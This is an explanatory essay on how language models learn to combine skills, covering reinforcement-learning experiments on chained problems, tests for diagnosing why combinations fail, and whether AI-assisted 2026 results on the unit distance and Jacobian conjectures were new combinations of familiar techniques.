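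Seeing some combinations before RL isn't always enough either. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer on chains of one and two string functions, then used RL on chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, even with twice as many attempts, so it learned nothing from RL.

The researchers solved this with a short warm-up on longer chains, using answers the model produced itself. The model worked out one function at a time, using each result as the next input, and the researchers then trained it on the complete chains. Only 77% of these answers were correct, but RL then improved the model steadily. This method is attractive for hard problems because nobody has to know the answers to the warm-up examples.

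Someone has to supply the breakdown into steps and a correct way to join the results. Shin and colleagues show how the joining can fail in long addition. Splitting 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 and 60 + 45 gives 33 and 105. Writing these side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405, so the model can train on a wrong answer even when it does every part correctly.

### Chains, switches and branches

String functions form a simple chain, in which each step uses only the previous step's result. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Yu He and colleagues distinguish three levels of dependency between steps and compare training on single operations with training on sequences at each level.

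| Level | How the steps depend on each other | Example | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chain that repeats one skill | Many insertions into a list | Staying correct over many steps |
| 2 | A chain with several skills | Insertions and deletions mixed | Switching between skills |
| 3 | Branches that later merge | Building a segment tree | Using results from much earlier |

A segment tree can store the totals of different stretches of a list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, a solver adds 3 + 1 to get 4 and 4 + 2 to get 6, then merges these totals into 10. By the time the solver merges them, the first total is no longer the last thing it wrote.

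The tasks at the first two levels use five data structures, including arrays and search trees. In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained for the same number of RL steps on either kind of problem. It trained on problem lengths of 5 to 10 and was tested on lengths of up to 30.

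Training on single operations improved those operations but barely improved repeated insertions, and it gave little or no gain on mixed insertions and deletions. Two other models showed the same pattern. At the third level, every version of the model performed the single operations almost perfectly. But after single-operation training, accuracy on whole trees was hardly better than before and quickly fell to near zero as the problems grew. Training on whole trees worked much better, although accuracy still dropped sharply with problem size.

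Transfer in the other direction was much easier. Models trained on sequences did about as well on single operations as models trained only on single operations. Yu He and colleagues found the same one-way transfer in a pilot study of software tools, where some requests need one tool call and others need several.

Sequence training still worked when search trees had different shapes from those in training. But gains were modest on tasks that needed a skill the training had not taught, such as working in several dimensions or translating a story about clinic appointments into a data structure. The main tests also use operations that the training had already combined, so they are better evidence of length generalization than of success on unseen combinations.

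The training method also mattered. Models trained to imitate computer-generated worked solutions did well on problems of the lengths seen in training but much worse on longer ones. The drop was smaller with reinforcement learning, but it didn't disappear.

### Why the transfer goes one way

Part of the explanation is that errors compound, as the product rule describes. But training on single operations may also cover the wrong situations, in which case the model can fail much more often than the rule predicts.

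Yu He and colleagues prove an upper limit that includes both effects:

P(failure on the sequence) ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, averaged over the situations in their training data. To find C, we divide the average number of times each kind of situation arises in a correct solution by its share of that data, and take the largest result.

Suppose a ten-step task contains five ordinary steps and five that follow a switch between insertion and deletion. If each kind makes up half of the single-operation data, C is 5/0.5 = 10. With an error rate of 1%, the model fails at most 10 × 1% = 10% of the time. If situations like those after a switch make up only 5% of the data, C is 5/0.05 = 100, and the limit on the failure rate rises to 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

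This isn't just an artefact of the formula, because the model could make all its errors on the rare steps that follow a switch. It would then fail 20% of those steps and 67% of the sequences, while its error rate over the single-operation data would still average 1%.

Branches make the problem worse. In a segment tree, several operations may be ready at once, which never happens in a single-operation problem, so the limit no longer applies.

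In the other direction, from sequences to single operations, errors cannot compound. The first step of a sequence is a single operation. If a mistake there always ruins the answer, a model that solves 90% of sequences must get the first step right at least 90% of the time. The same holds for separate single-operation problems if they resemble those first steps.

Models don't always learn an individual skill from problems that mix it with others. Qu trained models that saw the digit-adding operation only inside mixed problems. With 300 such examples, the models occasionally solved a whole problem that used the operation, but they almost never managed it alone. It is therefore safer to keep some single-skill problems in the training data.

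### Linking mathematics problems

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models on combinations of ordinary competition problems. They linked two problems so that the answer to one supplies a number in the other. For example, the first problem might be to find X, the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. Those values are 2 and 5, so X is 7. If the second problem contains the number 1, they replace it with Y and state that Y is 6 less than X. The solver then has to find X before finishing the second problem.

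Linking problems also makes easy ones useful for training again. During RL on 12,000 problems from MATH, a 4-billion-parameter model soon solved about three quarters of them on every attempt. It learned nothing more from those problems because it had no failed attempts to compare with the successful ones.

Xu and colleagues tested models of four sizes on chains of three problems, after RL on either single problems or linked pairs.

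| Qwen3 model | RL on single problems | RL on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40% | 69% |
| 8B | 46% | 74% |
| 14B | 70% | 80% |
| 30B | 58% | 78% |

Training on linked pairs clearly prepared the models for longer chains. But a chain of three repeats the kind of link they had practised, so this is again partly length generalization. The gains on six ordinary benchmarks, which have no artificial links, are better evidence that the training helped more widely. With training sets of equal size, linked pairs raised the average score by 2 to 3 points for the three smaller models and by 11.5 points for the largest.

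The dependence between the problems seems to matter. The 4B model averaged 28.1% on the benchmarks after ordinary RL and 30.3% after RL on linked pairs. It averaged 24.8% after RL on the same problems placed side by side without a link, and 28.0% after RL on linked problems with the first answer given.

Deeper chains alone were not better, since training only on chains of three gave 29.8%. Increasing the depth in stages worked better. The average reached 34.4% when RL on pairs followed RL on single problems, and 36.4% after a further stage with chains of three. The additional stages also gave the model more training, which may explain part of the gain.

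### What to include in training

A trainer should first teach every skill and test it alone, then write problems that combine as few skills as is useful, usually two, and let the model try each problem perhaps 64 times. If the model sometimes succeeds, RL can begin. If it never does, a few hundred worked examples may be enough to get it started, although Qu's figures come from a toy task and a real one may need many more. Once the model solves these problems, the trainer can add ones that combine more skills.

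The combined problems should include the kinds of dependency found in the real task. Training on chains may not prepare a model well for a proof that develops two results separately and then uses both. Park and colleagues found on Countdown that some arrangements of steps were much harder to learn than others, even when the number of steps was the same.

Most of these training problems, like Skill-Mix, specify which skills to use. The string problems give the functions, and the data-structure problems list the operations in order. A model could learn from such problems to combine skills and still not try factoring on its own when given two polynomials.

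RL can teach some of this skill selection, as another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues shows. A model can solve their arithmetic problems by applying the steps in order, which suits problems that ask for the result, or by undoing the steps from the result, which suits problems that ask for the starting number. After training on worked examples that used a random method for each problem, a model solved 47% of problems with six to nine steps. RL raised this to 96%, mostly because the model quickly learned which method to use. Models that had seen only one method reached 51% or 58%, and RL never led them to invent the other. The worked examples should therefore show every method the model will need, and the RL problems should let the model choose among them.

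### A habit or a set of memorized pairs?

A model that is accurate on the combinations in its training data may have only memorized what to do for each pair of skills. To check, a trainer can teach some skills only on their own, keep them out of every combined problem, and then test the model on combinations of them. The combined training should improve accuracy on these combinations about as much as on the others if the model has learned a general habit of combining skills, but it won't improve it at all if the model has only memorized pairs.

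Shin and colleagues tested how well a model combines skills using Bash pipelines, in which each text-processing command passes its output to the next. Their model learned 119 commands individually, but 30 of them never appeared in its training pipelines. It got 88% of new pipelines right when all the commands had appeared in training pipelines, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. The model had learned something general about combining commands, but it did much better with those it had practised combining. This is a good reason to include every important skill in at least a few training combinations.

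In Zhao and colleagues' results, LLaMA seems to have learned something more like a general habit of combining skills. Training on all the texts, rather than only the single-skill ones, raised its success at k = 2 by 36 points for skills it had been trained to combine and by 35 points for skills it had not. The gains are a fairer comparison than the final scores because the held-out skills were easier to combine from the start. But Skill-Mix uses the same instructions for every set of skills, so this habit may not extend to problems where the skills fit together in a new way.

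For the polynomial problem, a trainer could teach a model factoring and common divisors only separately, and use RL on combinations of other mathematical skills. A second copy of the model would get the same amount of RL on single skills. If the first copy did clearly better at finding common divisors of polynomials, with no hint about the method, it would have learned a habit of combining skills that extends to pairs it wasn't trained on. If both copies failed, the trainer could tell them to factor first, to check whether they had failed only because they didn't think of factoring.

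## How to find out why a model fails a combination

Telling a model to factor first is one of several easy tests that help explain why it failed. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. More practice at factoring will help a model that factors badly, but not one that factors well when told to and never does so unprompted.

### Five causes and their tests

The table uses the greatest common divisor of two polynomials as its example.

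| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A skill is missing | The model never factors a polynomial correctly | Ask for the skill alone, many times, on new problems |
| A skill is unreliable | It factors some polynomials correctly and others wrongly | Measure each skill's success rate and apply the product rule |
| It doesn't see which skills apply | It looks for real roots, or guesses | Name the skills, but give no results |
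| It passes results between steps wrongly | It factors both polynomials correctly, then compares the wrong factors | Give it its own factors in a fresh prompt |
| The problem needs a strategy outside the list | Every listed skill works, and naming them doesn't help | Describe the missing strategy |

The tests work best on one fixed set of new problems, so that only the help changes. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 problems, while the product rule predicts 77 from its success on the separate skills. With a hint to factor both polynomials and pick out the shared factors, it solves 72. Skill selection then explains most of the failures, and unreliable skills explain most of the rest. If the hint instead raises the score only to 25, although the model writes down the correct factors for 80 problems, it is probably going wrong when it uses those factors in the next step.

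A popular test is to give the model an intermediate answer, but the result is ambiguous. For example, a model that solves a problem only when given the factors may be unable to factor, may factor unreliably, or may not have thought of factoring. Giving the model factors that it already found on its own is a more specific test, because it changes only how the result reaches the next step.

A missing skill and a very unreliable one look the same in a small test. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model puzzles in a programming language they had invented. One puzzle was to write a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. The model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. This is strong evidence of a missing skill, but a model that could solve a given puzzle 2% of the time would still fail all 128 attempts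 about 8% of the time.

A model may be able to learn a skill it lacks. In one experiment, researchers first rewarded a model for each test case its program passed, then only for programs that passed them all. The model ended up solving every puzzle of one type. With the same approach, the success rate on a harder type stayed at zero.

Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal failures that don't fit the table. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on OMEGA, their benchmark of generated mathematics problems, and found that about 38% of its wrong responses had contained the right answer earlier. They also found that on matrix rank problems, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40% as the matrices grew, and the model guessed instead. Its remaining calculations became more accurate, so more arithmetic practice would have been the wrong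 remedy.

### Adding help until the model succeeds

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) automates the test of supplying intermediate answers. A "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits each question into steps and solves them. In one question from GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The steps are to add up the eggs she uses (7), subtract them from 16 (9) and multiply by the price ($18). The teacher then writes one version of the question that includes the 7 and another that includes both the 7 and the 9, but never one that includes the final answer.

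If a model fails the original question and the first version but solves the second, it needs the answers to at least two steps. We can call this minimum h, which is 0 for a question the model solves alone. Some questions have no h, because the model fails them even when given the answer to every step except the last.

An and colleagues applied this to six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a set of difficult competition problems, and questions about dates and times. They kept a question only if the teacher could solve every version of it, which removed 42% of the competition problems. The remaining problems were probably easier, since one model's accuracy was 46% on them and 37% on the full set.

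Only the time questions had enough problems per combination of skills to compare models on each combination. A typical question is how many half-hour meetings Brandon and Levi can hold if meetings must start on the hour or half hour. Brandon is free from 11 to 12:30 and from 2:30 to 4:30, and Levi from 9 to 11:30 and from 4:30 to 5. Both are free only from 11 to 11:30, so the answer is 1. The table compares 65 scheduling problems like this one with 61 problems that require both converting units of time and adding or subtracting durations.

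| Model | Scheduling: solved alone | Average help | Never solved | Units and durations: solved alone | Average help | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 3.0 | 23% | 46% | 1.9 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 2.5 | 5% | 67% | 1.5 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 3.1 | 22% | 10% | 3.7 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 2.7 | 8% | 13% | 3.4 | 28% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 2% | 2.9 | 25% | 10% | 3.2 | 31% |
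| Granite 3.3 8B | 11% | 2.8 | 8% | 21% | 2.0 | 0% |

A model could get at most four steps of help on these problems. The average seems to cover only the problems that a model solved with some help. Qwen2.5 7B needed help with 33% of the unit problems, so its average could not exceed 1.3 if the others counted as zeros.

Scheduling was hard for every model, but results on the unit problems varied. Qwen2.5 7B solved two thirds of the unit problems without help, while Llama 3.2 3B failed most of them even with all the help available. Overall scores can hide such differences. Qwen2.5 3B and Granite 3.3 8B both scored about 32% on the time questions, but Qwen2.5 3B never solved 23% of the scheduling problems, compared with 8% for Granite 3.3 8B.

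The value of h measures how much help a model needs, but not why. Solving the first steps for a model also leaves it fewer chances to make a mistake. If a model is 80% reliable at each of five steps, it solves 33% of problems alone, 51% with two steps supplied and 80% with four. So it would need help with many problems even if it had no particular weakness. Each version of a question also gives the model another chance to succeed.

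An and colleagues took time questions that three of the models had failed alone but solved with help, and replaced the supplied answers with placeholders. Accuracy fell to between 8% and 14%, so the models needed the answers and not just the new wording. This also seems to be weak evidence against skill selection as the main cause, because a question with placeholders still outlines the first steps.

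The paper concludes that models often have a skill but can't use it in context, but its evidence is mixed. Converting units of time was a frequent obstacle in longer problems, although the models did fairly well at it in isolation (33% to 70%). But the product rule implies that a model that fails at a skill at least 30% of the time will often get longer problems wrong, even if context makes the skill no harder.

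Some of the isolated tests also look faulty. The models scored only 11% to 29% at extracting numbers from a GSM8K story, yet they solved 78% to 94% of whole GSM8K problems, which requires extracting the numbers. One likely reason for the low scores is that a step such as "Determine the total number of eggs produced each day" makes little sense without the story. Each isolated test should include all the information needed to apply the skill.

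The results don't depend heavily on the choice of teacher. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the time questions instead, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common obstacles stayed the same. STaD is therefore a good way to find where solutions go wrong, and the tests in the first table can then help explain why.

### When examples of the separate skills hurt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that putting worked examples of a skill in the prompt to test whether a model lacks it can backfire. They gave 12 open models nine tasks that each combine two simple operations, marked with symbols. In one task, an asterisk before two words tells the model to replace each word with its opposite, and a hash sign after them tells it to swap them, so "* Rich Humble #" becomes "Proud Poor". The models could already handle opposites and word order, but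 had to work out from the examples what the symbols meant.

Accuracy rose with more examples of the whole combination but usually fell with more examples of the separate operations. For Llama 13B, it fell by 7.5% on average when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30.

In their wrong answers, the models often performed only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seem to have matched the new problem to whichever examples shared a symbol with it, without recognising that it needed both. An answer that would be right if the problem had only one of its steps is therefore a sign that the model selected skills poorly.

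Showing the intermediate step in the examples of the combination did not always help. Given "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as its first step. It then only had to swap the words to get "Disrespect Shrink", but it also took their opposites again and wrote "Respect Grow". The model could perform both operations but applied one of them at the wrong point.

Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps. An example of swapping left step 1 blank and showed the words before and after the swap as steps 2 and 3. The table gives average accuracy for four of the models, with 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination.

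| Model | Answers only | Intermediate steps shown | Steps labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 56% | 51% | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71% | 78% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58% | 61% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 92% | 91% |

Labels worked better than plain intermediate steps for 11 of the 12 models. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which did very well with either, so stronger models may not need the labels. However, the study did not include the strongest models of its time. If examples of a skill lower a model's score on a combination, that does not show that the model lacks the skill or that practising it is harmful. The test is worth repeating with examples that show where each skill belongs.

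### Three kinds of unfamiliar problem

OMEGA tries to separate some of these causes by controlling what a model is trained on. Its three kinds of test follow Boden's three types of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring what an established way of thinking allows, and transforming that way of thinking so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

Sun and colleagues turned these into pairs of training and test problems, using 40 programs that generate problems in six areas of mathematics. The exploratory tests use harder problems of a practised type, and the compositional tests require two skills that the model has practised only separately. The transformative tests use problems that look like the practised ones, but the practised method is supposed to fail or become very cumbersome.

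Whether a problem is exploratory or compositional depends on the model's training as well as on the problem. For example, one OMEGA problem asks for the number of rectangles whose sides lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon. The problem is exploratory for a model that has practised counting rectangles in an octagon. OMEGA also uses it as a compositional problem for a model that has practised rotating polygons and, separately, counting patterns in strings of letters.

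The main experiments used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 problems at a time. Sun and colleagues report that in the exploratory tests, accuracy rose by an average of 38 points on the practised level and 19 points on somewhat harder problems. On logic puzzles, it rose from 30% to 91% at the practised level and reached 83% on harder ones. But accuracy on the hardest GCD problems stayed at 3%, even after training on every easier level.

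### Why the combinations failed

RL also improved many of the separate skills in the compositional tests, but Sun and colleagues report that it typically added less than 6 points on the combinations. It barely improved results on the GCD of polynomials. They suggest that the model had learned patterns specific to each skill instead of a flexible way to use the skills.

For at least one pair of skills, weakness at one skill can explain the model's low score on the combination. After training, the model solved 69% of the polygon-rotation problems but only 16% of the letter-pattern problems. The product rule therefore predicts 11% success on the rectangle problems, which need both skills. The model solved 20% of them, up from 5% before training, so its low score is no evidence that it was bad at combining these skills.

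It is also doubtful whether the two listed skills are the right ones. The paper points out that counting rectangles is mathematically equivalent to counting patterns in a string. A solver who doesn't notice this gets little help from practising letter patterns.

Another compositional problem involves this matrix:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | 1 | a |

The task is to count the choices of whole numbers a, b and c from 3 to 10 that give the matrix rank 3. The rank is 3 unless the determinant, a³ − 2ab + 2b² + c − 2ac, is zero. Of the 512 choices, only a = 3, b = 4, c = 7 makes it zero, so the answer is 511. The model's training covered finding ranks of given matrices and calculating probabilities for shuffled letters. Neither obviously teaches it to search for whole-number solutions of an equation, so the problem may need a skill that is missing from the list.

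Sun and colleagues also checked whether the choice of training skills mattered, by replacing both skills with GCDs and linear equations.

| Test problems | Before RL | After RL on the chosen skills | After RL on GCDs and linear equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting matrices of a given rank | 30% | 38% | 12% |
| Counting rectangles in a polygon | 5% | 20% | 2% |

The chosen skills helped more than the substitutes, but each compositional test has only 20 to 50 problems and the paper gives no error bars, so the rise from 30% to 38% could easily be chance.

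The follow-up study of programming, *RL Grokking Recipe*, had much better results. A model learned to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, practising features such as a rotating box, a moving box and gravity separately. On several unseen combinations, its score rose from near zero to 60–70%. The researchers think programming went better because a programmer can often combine two features by merging the code for each, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new plan. This seems plausible, and other studies in which RL taught models to combine skills also used tasks where it was clear how to join the steps.

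### Was the new strategy missing, or just not chosen?

The transformative tests produced the weakest results. The untrained model usually scored below 20% on them, and after RL it often scored 0%. Sun and colleagues conclude that RL struggles to produce new strategies. But some of these strategies are standard techniques, so the model may have known them and failed to choose them.

In one training problem, the model has to count the different five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. The suggested method is to count the words with three, two and one c's separately, which gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130 words. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Here, counting all the words possible with unlimited letters and subtracting those that break the limit is much quicker. There are 3ⁿ words in total, and only three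 use a letter n times, which is one more than the supply allows, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

Overcounting and subtracting is a standard technique in combinatorics textbooks, and Qwen's pretraining very probably included it. *RL Grokking Recipe* accepts that the kinds of mathematics in OMEGA could plausibly occur in pretraining data. The RL could also have made the model less likely to use the technique, since it rewarded another method on every training problem. Choosing this technique hardly transforms a way of thinking, in Boden's sense.

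A result on matrices seems to support this reading. In the training problems, the model has to find the rank of a matrix of ordinary numbers, which it can do by eliminating entries row by row. The transformative problems include matrices with a chessboard pattern of ones and zeros. Their odd rows are all the same and so are their even rows, so the rank is 2 whatever the size of the matrix. The model solved 70% of the transformative problems before RL. After RL, that score fell by 30 points, while its score on the training problems rose by 56 points.

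However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Row elimination also works quickly on the chessboard matrix, because subtracting identical rows leaves zeros. The model may never have used a different strategy, and the drop could have another cause, such as overfitting to small matrices of particular numbers.

The practised method also works on other problems in this category. One asks for the number of paths across a 10 × 10 grid with a wall that leaves a single gap. A solver can write the number of routes to each cell, adding the numbers from the left and from below, and soon reach the answer of 10. Another asks for the integral of

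(1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)(1 − x + x² − x³ + x⁴),

which a patient solver can simply multiply out. A failure on these problems isn't good evidence that a model lacks a new strategy, because it doesn't need one.

The selection reading is weakest for the equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The practised method fails, and the substitution that solves it, x = t − 2/t, is much less common than overcounting. A model might have seen the substitution in pretraining without learning to use it. The same could be true of overcounting, and RL on other problems would not necessarily teach the missing skill.

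Testing the skill alone and then giving a hint would help show whether the model lacks the skill or fails to select it. One could first ask the model how many four-digit codes repeat at least one digit. There are 10,000 codes, of which 5,040 have four different digits, so the answer is 4,960. If the model reliably solves such problems by subtraction, it has the skill. One could then give it the letter problem with and without the advice to count too many words and subtract. If it has the skill but succeeds only with the advice, it failed to select the skill on its own. If it can't solve the simpler problems, success with the advice is less informative, because the advice may have taught it the technique.

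Sun and colleagues print such a hint beside the letter problem, but they don't appear to report any results with the hint in the prompt. Without that test, it seems more likely that the model fails the letter problem because it selects the wrong skills, and fails the equation because it lacks a strategy. A single score for all the transformative problems combines these two kinds of failure.

### Results from newer models

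These RL experiments used a 2024 model that was small even then. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025 without further training. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini did best on the compositional problems, but all four models did poorly on some of the transformative ones.

Scores for 2026 models on OMEGA's separate categories don't appear to be public. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* lists overall scores for several open models from 2025. The best, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think, reached 50.8%, but you can't tell from an overall score which kind of problem they failed.

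Other results suggest that current models are much better at choosing a method. The website Enterprise DNA reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad in a test by MathArena, an evaluation platform run by ETH Zurich. The best models had scored close to zero a year earlier. Contestants must write six proofs without being told which techniques to use. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) also cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem as a sign that models have some ability to reason beyond their training data.

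OMEGA's near-zero scores are therefore a poor guide to the limits of leading models today. Its pairs of training and test problems are still useful for diagnosing failures, especially if a tester runs each one with and without a hint.

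## How far real hard problems fit the account

OMEGA chose the skills for each problem before any model tried it. With an open research problem, people usually read the solution before deciding which skills the problem needed. That makes it too easy to conclude that the problem was a new combination of familiar skills.

### Judging from the finished proof

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line version of the disproof in the proof language Lean, taking only two earlier results as given. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so one could call any Lean proof a combination of familiar steps, even one that plainly needed a new idea. That description therefore doesn't show whether the disproof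 needed one.

Even when the proof is described in larger steps, a reader who knows the solution can usually find something similar to each of its ideas in an older paper. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman warns how tempting it is to "look at a completed proof and declare it obvious after the fact". He had once looked for a counterexample himself and made no progress.

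Proofs also get simpler once people have studied them. The model's proof balanced several prime numbers against each other. Will Sawin, another of the nine, noticed after reading it that one prime is enough. A list of skills based on the simpler proof would leave out some of what the model did.

In a fair test, the tester lists the familiar techniques before anyone knows the solution and measures how reliable the model is at each. Once the problem is solved, someone else checks whether the solution uses only techniques on the list. The tester should also check the list against an older proof that experts agree needed a new idea. If the list covers that proof too, it is too broad for the test to show anything. Nobody appears to have done this for the mathematical results of 2026, so the judgements below all come from people who had seen the solutions.

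### Why familiar steps can be hard to find

A problem can consist entirely of familiar steps and still be extremely hard, because the right sequence is hard to find. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills and a problem needs a chain of ten. There are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible sequences, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. But if the model were given the right sequence and were 99% reliable at each skill, it would solve the problem about 90% of the time.

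Good solvers narrow the search. If the model can narrow each step to three plausible skills, only 59,049 sequences are left. Feedback helps even more. If the model can tell after each step whether it chose correctly, it needs at most 1,000 tries per step, or 10,000 for all ten steps, even without narrowing the choice of skills. Success on a long problem therefore depends heavily on how well the model guesses the next step and whether it can tell that it is making progress, and tests of the separate skills don't measure either one.

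Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, describes a way to measure this kind of difficulty. Suppose the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof is b bits long, and the expert then needs time t. The difficulty is roughly

2^b + t.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^b possible hints. It takes about 100 bits to specify one of 10³⁰ sequences and about 16 to specify one of 59,049. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length, since an expert would be slow to try it.

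This measure has an advantage over listing the ideas in a proof, because a proof that uses only known ideas can still need a long hint. But someone who has seen the proof has to write the hints, and it's easy to underestimate how much a hint reveals.

### The unit distance conjecture

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many of the pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid by that factor makes all these distances 1. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs. For large grids, this method gives a little more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives more than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero, once n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this bound,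 although ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the example that Alon and colleagues work out.

We can write the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. In this number system, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), which is why their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in two ways. A prime can split into more factors in number fields of higher degree, which are number systems where it takes more ordinary fractions to specify each number.

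The model generalized the grid by keeping the primes and the size of the numbers fixed and letting the degree grow without limit. A few primes then supply more and more factors, which yield more unit distances than the grid has. The more obvious approach is to choose one of these systems and take larger and larger pieces of it. Sawin shows that this looks hopeless because it leads back to Erdős's result whichever system one chooses.

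The table summarizes what Alon and colleagues say about the ingredients.

| Ingredient | What existed before |
|---|---|
| Treating the grid as a number system | A standard way to read Erdős's construction |
| A counting argument that produces many numbers of size 1 | A similar argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for another purpose |
| Endless sequences of number fields that stay manageable as their degree grows | Work by Golod and Shafarevich, since used in coding theory and sphere packing |
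| Sequences of this kind in which chosen primes split completely | Stronger results by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Letting the degree grow to place points in a plane | New for this problem |

The mathematicians differ on how much the last row matters. Gowers thinks the hints an expert would need are fairly short. The first is to look for a counterexample. A later one, which Sawin suggested, is to use number fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that the hints for Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances would be much longer, because the proof used several surprising ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine could have found the counterexample themselves in about the time they spent studying it, but nobody had a reason to bring them together.

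Arul Shankar thinks the result shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Tsimerman had thought of increasing the degree but found it too daunting to pursue. There are many ways to set up the construction, and it is hard to see in advance which will work. Thomas Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed to find the construction: time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, faith in other number systems, and enough knowledge of class field theory, the relevant branch of number theory.

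Both readings fit the account of difficulty if "let the degree grow" counts as a known skill. Mathematicians had made that move in other fields, so it seems reasonable to count it. The problem then looks like a new combination of known skills, with nearly all the difficulty in selecting them, since the obvious first attempt gives no sign of progress. But if the tester had listed skills in advance from the usual tools of discrete geometry, the list would have lacked most of the number theory, and the account would have predicted failure.

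### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions uses polynomials to calculate three new coordinates from a point's original three. Its Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two very close points to the same place. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question from 1939, is that other polynomials can then undo the map, so no two points, however far apart, end up in the same place.

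On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra, but finding the map is much harder, as Terence Tao (2026) shows in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. For a typical map of this kind, making the determinant constant requires satisfying about 1,300 equations, while each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would almost certainly have failed.

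Tao explains the example with mostly elementary ideas. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and most cubics can be made this way from three different pairs. For instance, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) equals (x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6), (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3) and (x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2). If the two factors have no root in common and their scaling is fixed, any small change to them changes the product. This multiplication map has nearly all the properties a counterexample needs, but its inputs don't form an ordinary three-dimensional space.

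The last step is to restrict the map to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary space. Tao calls it a miracle that such a slice exists, and he had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it. The slice may still have been easier to find than this suggests. By Tao's analysis there are only three kinds of slice and one of them works, so a solver who had got that far could have tried all three. A later paper, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026), gives an explanation that does not depend on a choice of coordinates.

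In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to show how someone could have found a counterexample without AI. The method is to make the simplest choice at every stage. The third polynomial is x + x²y + x³z, and the other two contain z only to the first power. The Jacobian determinant then has a z² term, a z term and a remainder without z. Setting the first two to zero and the remainder to a constant gives a series of small equations, which lead to essentially Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

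Every step is elementary, but the starting point came from the answer, Alpöge's map. A former student, Stefan Maubach, had pointed out that the map's third polynomial can't occur in an invertible map because it factors into x(2 − 3xy − x²z). Van den Essen's own third polynomial, x(1 + xy + x²z), has the same terms with different coefficients. Van den Essen also wrongly thought it "too much to hope for" that the even simpler x + x²y could be part of a three-dimensional counterexample. A change of coordinates in the finished map shows that it can.

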